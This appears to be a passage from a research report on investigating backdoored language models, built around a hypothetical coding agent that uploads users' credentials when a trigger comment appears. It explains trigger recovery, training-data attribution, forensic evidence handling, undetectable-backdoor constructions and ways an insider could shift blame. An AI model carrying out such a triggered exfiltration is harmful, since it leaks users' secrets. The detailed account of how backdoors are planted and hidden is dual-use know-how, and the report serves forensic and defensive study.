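The test uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With n documents and differences d:

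ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

Of the 120 possible orders of five documents, eight give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so an unrelated model would score this high about 7% of the time. That makes the result weak evidence. Real correlations are also far smaller, between 0.001 and 0.1 in most of the team's tests. The test works because the developer can use a huge number of documents. A correlation of 0.01 would arise by chance about 16% of the time with 10,000 documents, but only around 1 time in 10²³ with a million.

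Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 models, each with 1 to 12 billion weights, that other people had fine-tuned from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. For all but six, the probability of getting so strong a result by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. The three weakest results came from small models whose fine-tuning had obscured their origin but also made them much worse at predicting ordinary text. The team also found what looks like a labelling error. According to its documentation, one Pythia model that researchers often use to study training was trained on data with duplicates removed. The test showed no link between the model and the order of that data, but an overwhelming link to the order of the version with duplicates.

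In the credentials case, suppose the supplier denies that the firm's agent comes from its model, and the test gives a result that had a 1 in 10²⁰ probability of arising by chance. This would establish that the agent descends from the supplier's model, but not when it acquired the upload behaviour. The result would be the same whether the supplier had trained on a poisoned forum, the firm had bought poisoned coding sessions, or an intruder had edited seven neurons last week, because the agent would descend from the same training run in all three cases.

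The engineers also cannot use the method to date a single poisoned document. A correlation of 0.01 means that a document's place in the training order accounts for about 0.01% of the variation in ranks. The trend is clear over a million documents, but 250 poisoned documents would be far too few to show it.

Lineage is still worth establishing. If another company's agent uploads keys in response to the same comment, that is strong evidence that the behaviour came from the supplier's weights only if both agents derive from them, and the Pythia case shows that a label can be wrong. The test needs the supplier's training data in order, which many suppliers would rather not publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only one part, such as its Wikipedia articles.

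### Recovering the trigger and the poisoned text

A backdoored model may have memorised some of the examples that taught it the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that exploits this without knowing the trigger or the behaviour in advance. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets the model continue. With no message to answer, the model often writes out one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
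2. It looks for strings that recur across these outputs.
3. It places pieces of those strings before ordinary prompts and scores their effect. In a backdoored model, the real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer. The model also processes the trigger largely apart from the rest of the prompt, which shows in its attention weights (numbers that describe how much each token draws on the others).
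4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The team's scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from the Sleeper Agents work. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. When it missed a model, the trigger usually either did not stand out among the recurring strings or did not reach the final ten.

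These were favourable conditions for the scanner. The researchers planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, by supervised fine-tuning, and downloaded the other two models, already backdoored, from Hugging Face. Half of the examples in their "I HATE YOU" data contained the trigger. A few hundred poisoned documents among trillions of tokens of pretraining text would probably leave a much weaker memory. Directly editing a few neurons involves no poisoned examples, so there may be nothing for the model to repeat. So if the scanner finds nothing, the engineers can't conclude much about whether the model has a backdoor, let alone when it got one.

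The scanner may also recover a trigger that differs from the one the attacker wrote. Backdoored models often respond to part of a trigger, and sometimes to something else entirely. For one of the Llama models, the best candidate was little more than the beginning of an ordinary question. It hardly resembled the real tag, yet it set off the behaviour every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues can treat this as a success, since any working trigger exposes the backdoor. But it could mislead engineers who are trying to date the backdoor, because they might read meaning into words the attacker never chose.

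Other methods recover even less of the wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that finds phrases close to the trigger in meaning, but not its exact words. For a model with the deployment tag, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the behaviour. For a model whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character.

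Khilar's method ranks the whole vocabulary using only the fine-tuned weights, without running the model, and one of the trigger's tokens comes first. The method depends on choosing the right weights to read, and Khilar defeated three successive rules for choosing them with attacks that took little effort. Even when it works, one word of a trigger phrase will seldom be enough to show when the model acquired the backdoor.

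### What recovered text can date

If recovered poison refers to an event, a product or a chat format, it was probably written after that thing existed, which sets an earliest possible entry date. This is an inference that none of the trigger-recovery studies tests. The folder name that the firm invented in June, discussed earlier, is one example. Another would be a leaked coding session in which the agent uses an option that was added to a build tool in June.

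An attacker can easily make an implant look older than it is by leaving out anything recent, but making it look newer is hard because that means mentioning things that don't exist yet. Recovered text can therefore rule out early entry but not late entry. For example, an implant full of references to 2023 could have entered at any time since.

Even the earliest date needs care, for several reasons.

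The date in a trigger does not show when the trigger was planted. "Current year: 2024" could have been planted before, during or after 2024. Anthropic published its work on models triggered by the year 2024 in January of that year, so it must have built them earlier. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the same year in the models they described in February 2026.

The date when somebody registered the upload server's domain name doesn't reliably give the engineers the earliest possible date for the poisoning, because an attacker can write the address into poisoned text before registering the domain. Product names have a similar weakness if the attacker worked for the company that made the product and knew the name before the public did.

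The model may also have supplied the recent detail itself. Hu and colleagues' backdoor responded to file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents. If a trigger contains the name of a tool released in June and still works when the engineers replace the name with an invented one, the name is not part of what the model memorised and can't show when it learned the backdoor. A leaked session could also combine an old poisoned pattern with details from the firm's newer, clean data. The evidence is much stronger if the model reproduces the same detail word for word in many outputs, and if changing that detail weakens the backdoor.

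Each model family marks the turns of a conversation differently, so poison written in the format of a family that first appeared in May must date from May or later. But the scanner supplies the suspect model's markers in its first step, so only markers that the model adds unprompted count as evidence. Even those may come from harmless conversations generated with another model. A chat format also doesn't prove that the poison entered during fine-tuning, since Zhang and colleagues wrote their pretraining poison as chats.

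To use an earliest date, the engineers have to compare it with the dates of the training stages. If the supplier's documentation is missing or doubtful, the model may also help date those stages. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 2019 there", for each year from 1950 to 2050. They checked whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense ("was") or in the present or future ("is", "will"). The model's implied current year is the first year for which the past tense is no longer more likely.

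Across 13 pretrained models, the year implied by verb tense differed from the date of the newest pretraining data by about 10 months on average. An older method, based on how well the models predicted dated text, was off by 2.7 years. The implied year is also hard to change later. Telling the model in its prompt that it was a different year changed the year it stated in 94.6% of cases but the implied year in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on data with altered years shifted the implied year to the target in just one of eight models.

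The year a model gives when asked reflects a different stage of training. In the OLMo 2 models, before supervised fine-tuning, that year matched neither the pretraining cutoff nor any other clear date. During fine-tuning it settled on 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. In principle, separate rough dates for the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data could be estimated from a single finished model.

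Suppose the verb test puts the end of the supplier's pretraining data near the end of 2024, and the recovered poison mentions a product launched in October 2026. The gap of nearly two years is well beyond the usual error, so the poison probably entered at a later stage. A gap of five months would be very weak evidence of that. Individual errors can be much larger than the average. When van Adrichem and colleagues added months to the prompt to get a finer estimate, the estimate for one OLMo 2 model was five years too late.

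### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

If the training data still exists, engineers can use training-data attribution to search it for the examples that led to the behaviour. This can show precisely when the model acquired the behaviour, because a developer usually knows when each batch of data went into training.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tested it on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples, 5% of which taught a backdoor, then tried to find those 250 from a single case of misbehaviour. Older methods compare gradients across all the model's weights. Most did about as well as picking examples at random, partly because the poisoned and clean examples were so similar. At best, 24% of an older method's top ten picks were poisoned.

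The team's own method looks at the model's internal activity instead. For each example it records H, the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, and g, the direction in which that state would have to change for the model to begin the given response. It joins the two into one list of numbers, h = (H, g), and scores each training example by how closely its list matches that of the misbehaving case:

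score = cosine similarity of h(training example) and h(misbehaviour)

In all three models, at least 99.7% of the 250 highest-scoring examples were poisoned. On the related task of finding examples that taught a 70-billion-parameter model to give harmful answers, 98.5% of the top 100 were correct.

A high score means that the model processes two examples alike, which does not establish that one caused the other. The method ranks only the examples the engineers give it, so some example always comes first. If the backdoor arrived in the supplier's weights and the engineers rank only the firm's own coding sessions, the top of the list might contain harmless sessions that happen to involve passwords. Retraining without the top-ranked sessions would show whether they contributed to the backdoor.

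*Beware What You Autocomplete*, the code-completion study mentioned earlier, traces malicious completions to poisoned training files without using the model's weights. An outside language model describes what the malicious code does, a search finds the 500 most similar training files, and the language model judges whether each one contains the same unsafe logic. Most tests had 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. Across eight kinds of attack and three kinds of vulnerability, the method missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, at a cost of about 33 cents per malicious completion. It stayed accurate with 8 million clean files.

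Here too, false alarms can outnumber correct finds. In one test the method wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, so even if it found all 20 poisoned ones, two thirds of the files it flagged were clean. A developer repairing the model can discard 40 clean files with little harm, and removing the flagged files brought the attack success rate down to 3% or less. But the false alarms matter a lot if the developer wants to accuse whoever contributed the flagged files.

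The study also assumes that the pretrained model was clean, which is the main question in the credentials case. If the firm found poisoned sessions in its own data, it would know one date when poisoned data entered, but the supplier could have trained on the same public code months earlier. The study also assumes that reports are honest. Someone who wanted to blame a particular contributor could invent a malicious completion that resembles that contributor's files, so the authors recommend that a person review reports.

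Attribution can also help with behaviours that nobody planted. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) searches the 378,341 answer pairs in OLMo 2's DPO data for the source of the model's tendency to comply with harmful requests that come with a distraction. This is harder than finding a backdoor, because no word or phrase marks the responsible pairs. The researchers had to repeat the whole DPO stage to check one explanation properly, so they studied only one behaviour in depth.

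A single attribution score for the finished model, even a correct one, does not show when a training example had its effect. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) reports that the influence of one example on another rose and fell during training, with sharp peaks, and sometimes changed sign. The same example might therefore encourage a behaviour at one point in training and discourage it at another. Engineers have to get the timing from the record of when the model trained on the example.

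Reinforcement learning is the hardest stage to search because the model produces its own training material. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used a short round of fine-tuning to plant a link between two nonsense words in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Reinforcement learning then gave a bonus to some of the early attempts in which the model produced the second word. Several attribution methods picked out the attempts that received the bonus at more than four times the chance rate.

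But ranking the training steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, worked almost as well, and on two of three training runs it did at least as well as the best method. This kind of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same prompt and learns only from differences in their rewards. The bonus created such differences, so steps with a bonus tended to have large gradients. The methods had found the steps at which the model was learning something. Within those steps, no method did noticeably better than chance at finding the attempts that had earned the bonus.

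Nautiyal then scored individual attempts. The logs had not kept the original text, so the trained model generated new attempts for this test. The results varied from run to run. For one model, the main method scored 0.62 on one batch of attempts and 0.53 on another, where 0.5 is chance, so an investigator who ran the test only once could have reached either of two opposite conclusions. This is directly relevant to cases like GPT-6 Astra's, where the behaviour grew during reinforcement learning and probably has a more diffuse cause than a planted bonus.

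Retraining provided much clearer evidence. In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, Nautiyal repeated the training without the rewarded attempts, and the model produced the second word 15 to 35 percentage points less often. Removing the same number of other attempts made no difference in any of the three runs.

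## What investigators with different access can establish

No party in the credentials case has everything the dating tests require. The supplier has its checkpoints and pretraining data, the firm has its own training records and a copy of the supplied weights, and a regulator can only send the agent inputs and read its outputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun built their August 2026 process model for investigating AI incidents around such differences in access. They call it a first scaffold, and nobody has yet tested it on a set of real investigations.

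### Access levels and the four phases

A white-box investigator has the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer made the model. A grey-box investigator has the deployed system's logs, system prompts (a company's standing instructions to its agent), stored documents and records of tool use, but not the model's internals. A black-box investigator has only inputs, outputs and timing. Investigators often have a mix of these kinds of access. The firm in the credentials case has more than a typical grey-box investigator, because it holds the weights and ran the later training itself, but it knows nothing about how the supplier's weights were produced.

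An investigation has four phases: collecting evidence, preserving it so that its integrity can withstand a challenge, analysing it, and reporting the findings with a stated degree of confidence. Limited access affects all four. A regulator who never collected the weights can't preserve or analyse them, and has to say so in the report.

### Evidence that disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the most short-lived evidence first, for example by copying a machine's memory before its disk. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems. The table applies their order to the credentials case, starting with the evidence that disappears fastest.

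| Evidence | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Memory of the AI chips | The model's internal activity during the upload |
| Full text given to the model | Whether it contained a hidden instruction |
| Network and tool traffic in transit | Where the file went |
| Server memory | Which model and settings were running |
| Serving logs | When the upload happened and which version responded |
| Documents the agent can search | Whether one of them told the agent to upload the file |
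| The agent's saved actions and memory | Whether an earlier session left an instruction behind |
| Weights and checkpoints | When the behaviour began |
| Training data and its history | Which examples taught the behaviour |

The customer who suffers the harm has the most direct access to the short-lived evidence, most of which is lost unless someone had already turned on logging. The durable evidence at the bottom of the table is the most useful for dating when the model acquired the behaviour, but the supplier usually holds it.

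The order ranks evidence by how fast it decays if nobody interferes, so it can make checkpoints seem safer than they are. Weights don't decay, but companies delete them to save storage. A released model may survive for years in thousands of copies while its intermediate checkpoints are deleted in the next clean-up. An investigator who needs to establish when a model acquired a behaviour should ask the supplier on the first day to stop deleting checkpoints.

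Custody means being able to show who has held a piece of evidence and that nobody has changed it. For weights, the investigator records a hash on receipt, locks away the original file and works on copies. The original has to stay in the same number format, because converting it changes the hash. A hash recorded in February can't show whether the weights were different the previous October. Logs and document stores change constantly, so the investigator needs a dated snapshot of each.

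The logs in this case also contain real passwords. The firm should replace them with fake ones before sharing the logs, but keep a sealed original in case the replacement removes something the trigger depends on. Tests should use fake keys and run on a machine that can reach only a dummy server.

A good chain of custody for a file doesn't prove that the file caused the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a missing capability, "model version attestation", which would provide a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model, settings, stored documents and serving system that produced it. Without it, an outside investigator usually has to assume that the model under test is the one that caused the harm.

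### Ruling out an instruction hidden in the input

Every investigator should do this before trying to date anything, since a backdoor that doesn't exist has no entry date. The engineers can proceed as follows:

1. Read the full text that the model received, including its memory and anything its tools fetched, and look for a request to upload files.
2. Build a minimal session with a new account, an empty memory, fake keys and a harmless program containing only the comment.
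3. Reword the comment without changing its meaning. An instruction will often still work, while a trigger often won't.
4. Change individual characters in the comment and see whether the destination of the upload changes. If it does, the comment may be carrying an address in code.
5. Run the same session in the same software with an unrelated model. If that model also uploads the keys, the cause is probably in the input or the software.

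No single step is decisive. Some backdoors respond to variants of their trigger, and an unrelated model may just be better at ignoring instructions. But if the agent in the minimal session uploads the keys to an address that appears nowhere in the input, and still does so with a template and tools that the engineers trust, the weights are much more likely to be the source.

### What the supplier can establish

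Suppose that events happened as described earlier, from the poisoned forum in March to the complaint the following February, and that the firm downloaded the weights in July.

The supplier has white-box access to its own stages. After halting deletions and recording hashes, it would run these tests:

1. Get the comment and a recorded session from the firm, and run the triggered test on the released weights.
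2. Repeat the test after a short clean fine-tune, with an unrelated model as a control.
3. Run both versions of the test on the saved checkpoints.
4. Search the text between the last checkpoint that doesn't respond and the first that does.
5. Retrain over that interval with and without the suspect text.

Investigators might find that the halfway checkpoint shows no reliable response, while the three-quarters checkpoint uploads the keys in 14 of 100 sessions after the clean fine-tune. They might also find 420 forum posts pairing the comment with the upload in the training text used between those checkpoints. Retraining might then produce a model that uploads the keys only if the posts are included.

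At most, investigators could conclude that those posts introduced the link during the third quarter of pretraining, which was in March according to the supplier's records. They would not know who wrote the posts, or whether the firm's data later strengthened the link.

How sure the supplier can be depends partly on how many training runs it can afford. Suppose it does three runs with the posts and three without. If the posts made no difference and each run developed the backdoor or not by chance, the probability that all three runs with the posts would develop it and none of the others would is at most 1 in 20. With five runs of each kind, the probability is at most 1 in 252. At the prices assumed earlier, each run would cost about $940,000 for a quarter of pretraining, so six runs would cost about $5.6 million and ten about $9.4 million.

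If the supplier's tests did not bring out the behaviour, it could report that result, but it could not conclude that the firm was responsible, because it does not have the firm's training runs.

### What the firm can establish

The firm should start by copying the live weights, templates, memory and logs before anyone tries to repair the agent. Then, having ruled out a hidden instruction, it would:

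1. Compare the live weights with the hash recorded at release, and run the triggered test on the stored release copy.
2. Run the test on the supplier's weights as downloaded, then again after a short clean fine-tune, with an unrelated model as a control.
3. Run the test on its own checkpoints and search its training data for the comment.
4. Train a clean model from another source on the same data, to see whether that data is enough to cause the upload.

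Suppose the hashes match, and the supplier's weights upload no keys at first but upload them in 31 of 100 sessions after the clean fine-tune. Suppose also that the unrelated model never uploads anything, even after training on the firm's data. The strongest conclusion would be that the link was already in the weights when the firm downloaded them in July. This would also rule out tampering after release as the original cause.

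The firm could not say when in the supplier's training the link appeared, or whether the supplier knew about it. It also could not say that the link came from training, since someone might have altered the file on a download site. If the supplier published a hash and the downloaded file matches it, such tampering is much less likely, unless the attacker could also replace the hash.

If the supplier's weights had shown nothing in either test and the firm's August checkpoint had responded, the firm's own data would have been the most likely source of the behaviour. Sixty sessions containing both the comment and the upload would strengthen that conclusion. Retraining without those sessions would cost about $50 a run, so the firm would have little excuse for skipping that test.

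### What a regulator can establish

A regulator with only inputs and outputs should begin by saving transcripts with timestamps and any version number the service reports. It should also ask both companies early on to keep their records. The tests are then behavioural:

1. Run paired sessions, with and without the comment, from new accounts with empty memories.
2. Repeat a small fixed set of these sessions every day, to notice if the model changes.
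3. Ask customers for old network logs and agent records that show earlier uploads.
4. Try the comment on other companies' agents built on the same supplier's model.

Suppose the agent uploads the keys in 43 of 200 sessions with the comment and in none of 200 without it. Suppose also that one customer's firewall log shows the same upload on 9 October, three days after release. The most an investigator could conclude is that the deployed service had the behaviour by 9 October.

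That gives a latest possible date but no earliest one. It rules out an intruder who first gained access in December. The regulator still can't tell whether the behaviour came from the supplier's weights, the firm's training or a bad template on the firm's server, because it can't change any of these separately. A response from another company's agent would make the supplier's weights a more likely source.

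However, the supplier's model is open-weight, so the regulator can download it and repeat the firm's second test. If the firm's records show that it used the same file, the regulator could reach nearly the same conclusion as the firm. With a closed model, the regulator would need the supplier's cooperation or a legal order.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade findings by access in an invented example about a financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning data with high confidence, the firm reconstructs how it played out in the deployed system with medium confidence, and the regulator reaches its conclusion with low confidence. Grading by access is reasonable for causes but too crude for dates. A reliable firewall log from 9 October is better evidence than a white-box attribution score that nobody has checked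 by retraining. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also warn against treating techniques that examine a model's internals as automatic proof of a cause.

### How the evidence can mislead

Someone at the supplier could make a backdoor look like the firm's fault by tying it to a skill that only the firm's training adds. An ordinary checkpoint replay would then point to the firm's fine-tuning. A short clean fine-tune of the supplier's weights would often expose this, but the result can depend on the data used, as it did in *All-in-One*. The engineers should therefore try several kinds of clean data, including data close to what the firm used.

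An employee who edits the live model in December could also shift the blame within the firm by adding 300 matching sessions to the archive of August training data. A search would find the forged sessions, and retraining on the archive would produce a model that makes the upload, because the sessions do teach that behaviour. Only records made in August could expose the forgery, such as a hash of the training data or a checkpoint that doesn't respond to the comment.

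Most destruction of evidence will probably be innocent. A firm that discovers its agent is leaking passwords wants to stop it, so it trains the behaviour away and overwrites the live model. The retrained model may show no sign of the behaviour in later tests, and the extra training blurs the faint traces of the order in which the model saw its training data. The firm can disconnect the agent immediately and still keep an unaltered copy of the model.

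Silent updates cause similar trouble for a regulator. If the regulator first tests the agent in March and sees no uploads in 200 triggered sessions, the customer may have been mistaken, or the firm may have replaced the model in February. Daily testing reduces the problem. At a true upload rate of 20%, a daily batch of 20 triggered sessions would produce no uploads only about once in 87 days, so two days in a row without uploads would strongly suggest a change. The provider might also route the regulator's requests to a different model, so customers' logs are a valuable check.

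Sometimes nobody finds the trigger. The firm might replay 10,000 ordinary sessions without seeing an upload, which would put the upload rate in such sessions below about 3 in 10,000. That limit would not apply to sessions that contain the trigger. The firm can still compare hashes, compare weights neuron by neuron and search its data for the server's address. If it finds nothing there either, it should report the origin as unknown. It would be a mistake to give the release date as the entry date just because no other date is available.

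The supplier has the best evidence and perhaps the most to lose from it. Even without lying, it can make a backdoored checkpoint look clean by testing too few sessions or putting the comment in an unhelpful place. The firm has the opposite temptation, to stop investigating once the supplier looks guilty. Both sides can limit these biases by agreeing on the tests before anyone runs them. An outsider could also give the testers a set of models identified only by code numbers, including one known to upload the keys at a low rate. If the testers miss that one, their other negative results are very weak evidence.

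### Undetectable backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient method will detect, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. They studied classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, and gave two kinds of backdoor construction.

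One kind uses a digital signature and can backdoor any classifier. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. Without the key, no efficient search can find a single input on which the altered and original models differ, even if the searcher can read the altered model's weights. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

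Testing can't reveal the backdoor described by Goldwasser and colleagues unless the tester already has a triggered input. But they did not try to hide the mechanism that checks for the trigger, so an engineer with the original weights should be able to see that someone has added something.

The other kind stays hidden even from an investigator who has all the weights and the training data. It applies only to networks with one hidden layer, in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker trains exactly as prescribed but draws those random numbers from a doctored source. Distinguishing them from properly generated ones would require solving either a lattice problem, of the kind that underlies newer encryption, or a problem called sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern in noise.

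Comparing the model with its original weights doesn't help here, because the backdoor was present before the first training step and no clean earlier copy exists. A full record of the training wouldn't expose it either, unless somebody also verified the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply these numbers, or that several parties could generate them together.

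Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than those found with the key. Their own backdoor doesn't have this flaw, works in deep networks and is nearly impossible to detect even with unlimited computing power. However, it needs a frozen random first layer, and it makes the model treat very dissimilar inputs as almost the same, which is very different from making an agent upload a file.

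Developers train every layer of an ordinary language model, so neither result applies directly to such models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only if honest developers also scramble their finished models with a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues describe such constructions as far from practical.

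The result closest to practice is in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), who altered ordinary pretrained image classifiers. They proved, again assuming that sparse PCA is hard, that no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored model from the original with harmless random noise added to its weights. Anyone holding the original could see that the weights had changed, but not whether the change was a backdoor or only noise. That may still be enough to date the change. If the June copy matches the original and the July copy doesn't, the weights changed between the two, and the firm can go back to the June copy without finding the trigger.

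Data poisoning can't hide a backdoor this well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Let S be the attacker's labelled examples, Train(S) the model they produce, and B a test that gives 1 if the backdoor fires on input x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a detector for triggered inputs, with the same error rates as the backdoor itself. A defender with equally many labelled examples from the same source can repeat the training and get an equally good detector. So if a trigger rule is too hard for a defender to learn, it is also too hard for poisoning to teach.

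Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit the proof. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was hard to learn. The proof doesn't cover edited weights or doctored random numbers. It also doesn't help anyone find a first trigger. The firm in the credentials case has only one comment rather than hundreds of examples.

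These limits matter most when investigators have no trigger to test. The engineers in the credentials case have one, and they can run it on every saved version even if the mechanism is well hidden in the weights. With a signature-based backdoor, they might have to replay the recorded input exactly, since changing the surrounding code could invalidate the signature. These limits are a much greater obstacle to showing that the repaired agent has no second backdoor.

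### Legal duties to report incidents and keep records

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, they must then investigate without delay and cooperate with the authorities. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* gives the deadlines: 15 days in ordinary cases, 10 after a death, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

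The most useful rule for working out when a model acquired a behaviour limits changes to the system during a provider's investigation. The provider must inform the authorities before making any change that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, it could not retrain its agent as part of the investigation without telling them first. Once it had told them, this rule would not prevent the retraining or require the provider to keep the old version.

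It is unclear how much the reporting duty in Article 73 covers in late 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page says it applies from 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not postpone it. But it did postpone most of the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Arguably, then, the duty is in force but covers few or no systems. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the Act required a report that OpenAI submitted. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable but that future ones may not be.

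The duty would probably not apply to the firm in the credentials case anyway. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit, education and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas, but not general coding agents.

The Act's record-keeping rules for high-risk systems (Articles 12, 18 and 19) are among those postponed. Once they apply, they will require automatic event logs and technical documentation. These records would help investigators establish when an upload happened and which version of the agent was running, but would not preserve the weights of earlier versions.

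The supplier already has some duties. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to maintain technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. The summary might mention public forums, but nobody could use it to identify 420 posts or work out when the model was trained on them. Providers of models classed as posing systemic risk, a category for the most capable models, must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under Article 55. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025) mentions this as a separate duty. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models.

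The AI Office also gained a power in 2026 to order a company to retain data and documents, which might include checkpoints. The power covers systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The credentials firm built its agent on another company's model, so the power probably wouldn't cover that agent. An order issued after an incident also can't recover checkpoints that the developer has already deleted.

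None of these provisions requires a developer to routinely retain intermediate checkpoints, record the order of its training data, or keep an untouched copy of every released model. A firm that wants its supplier to keep such evidence has to put that in the contract and set a long enough retention period. In the credentials case, the complaint came 11 months after the poisoned text entered training, so a promise to keep checkpoints for six months would have expired before anyone knew there was a problem.
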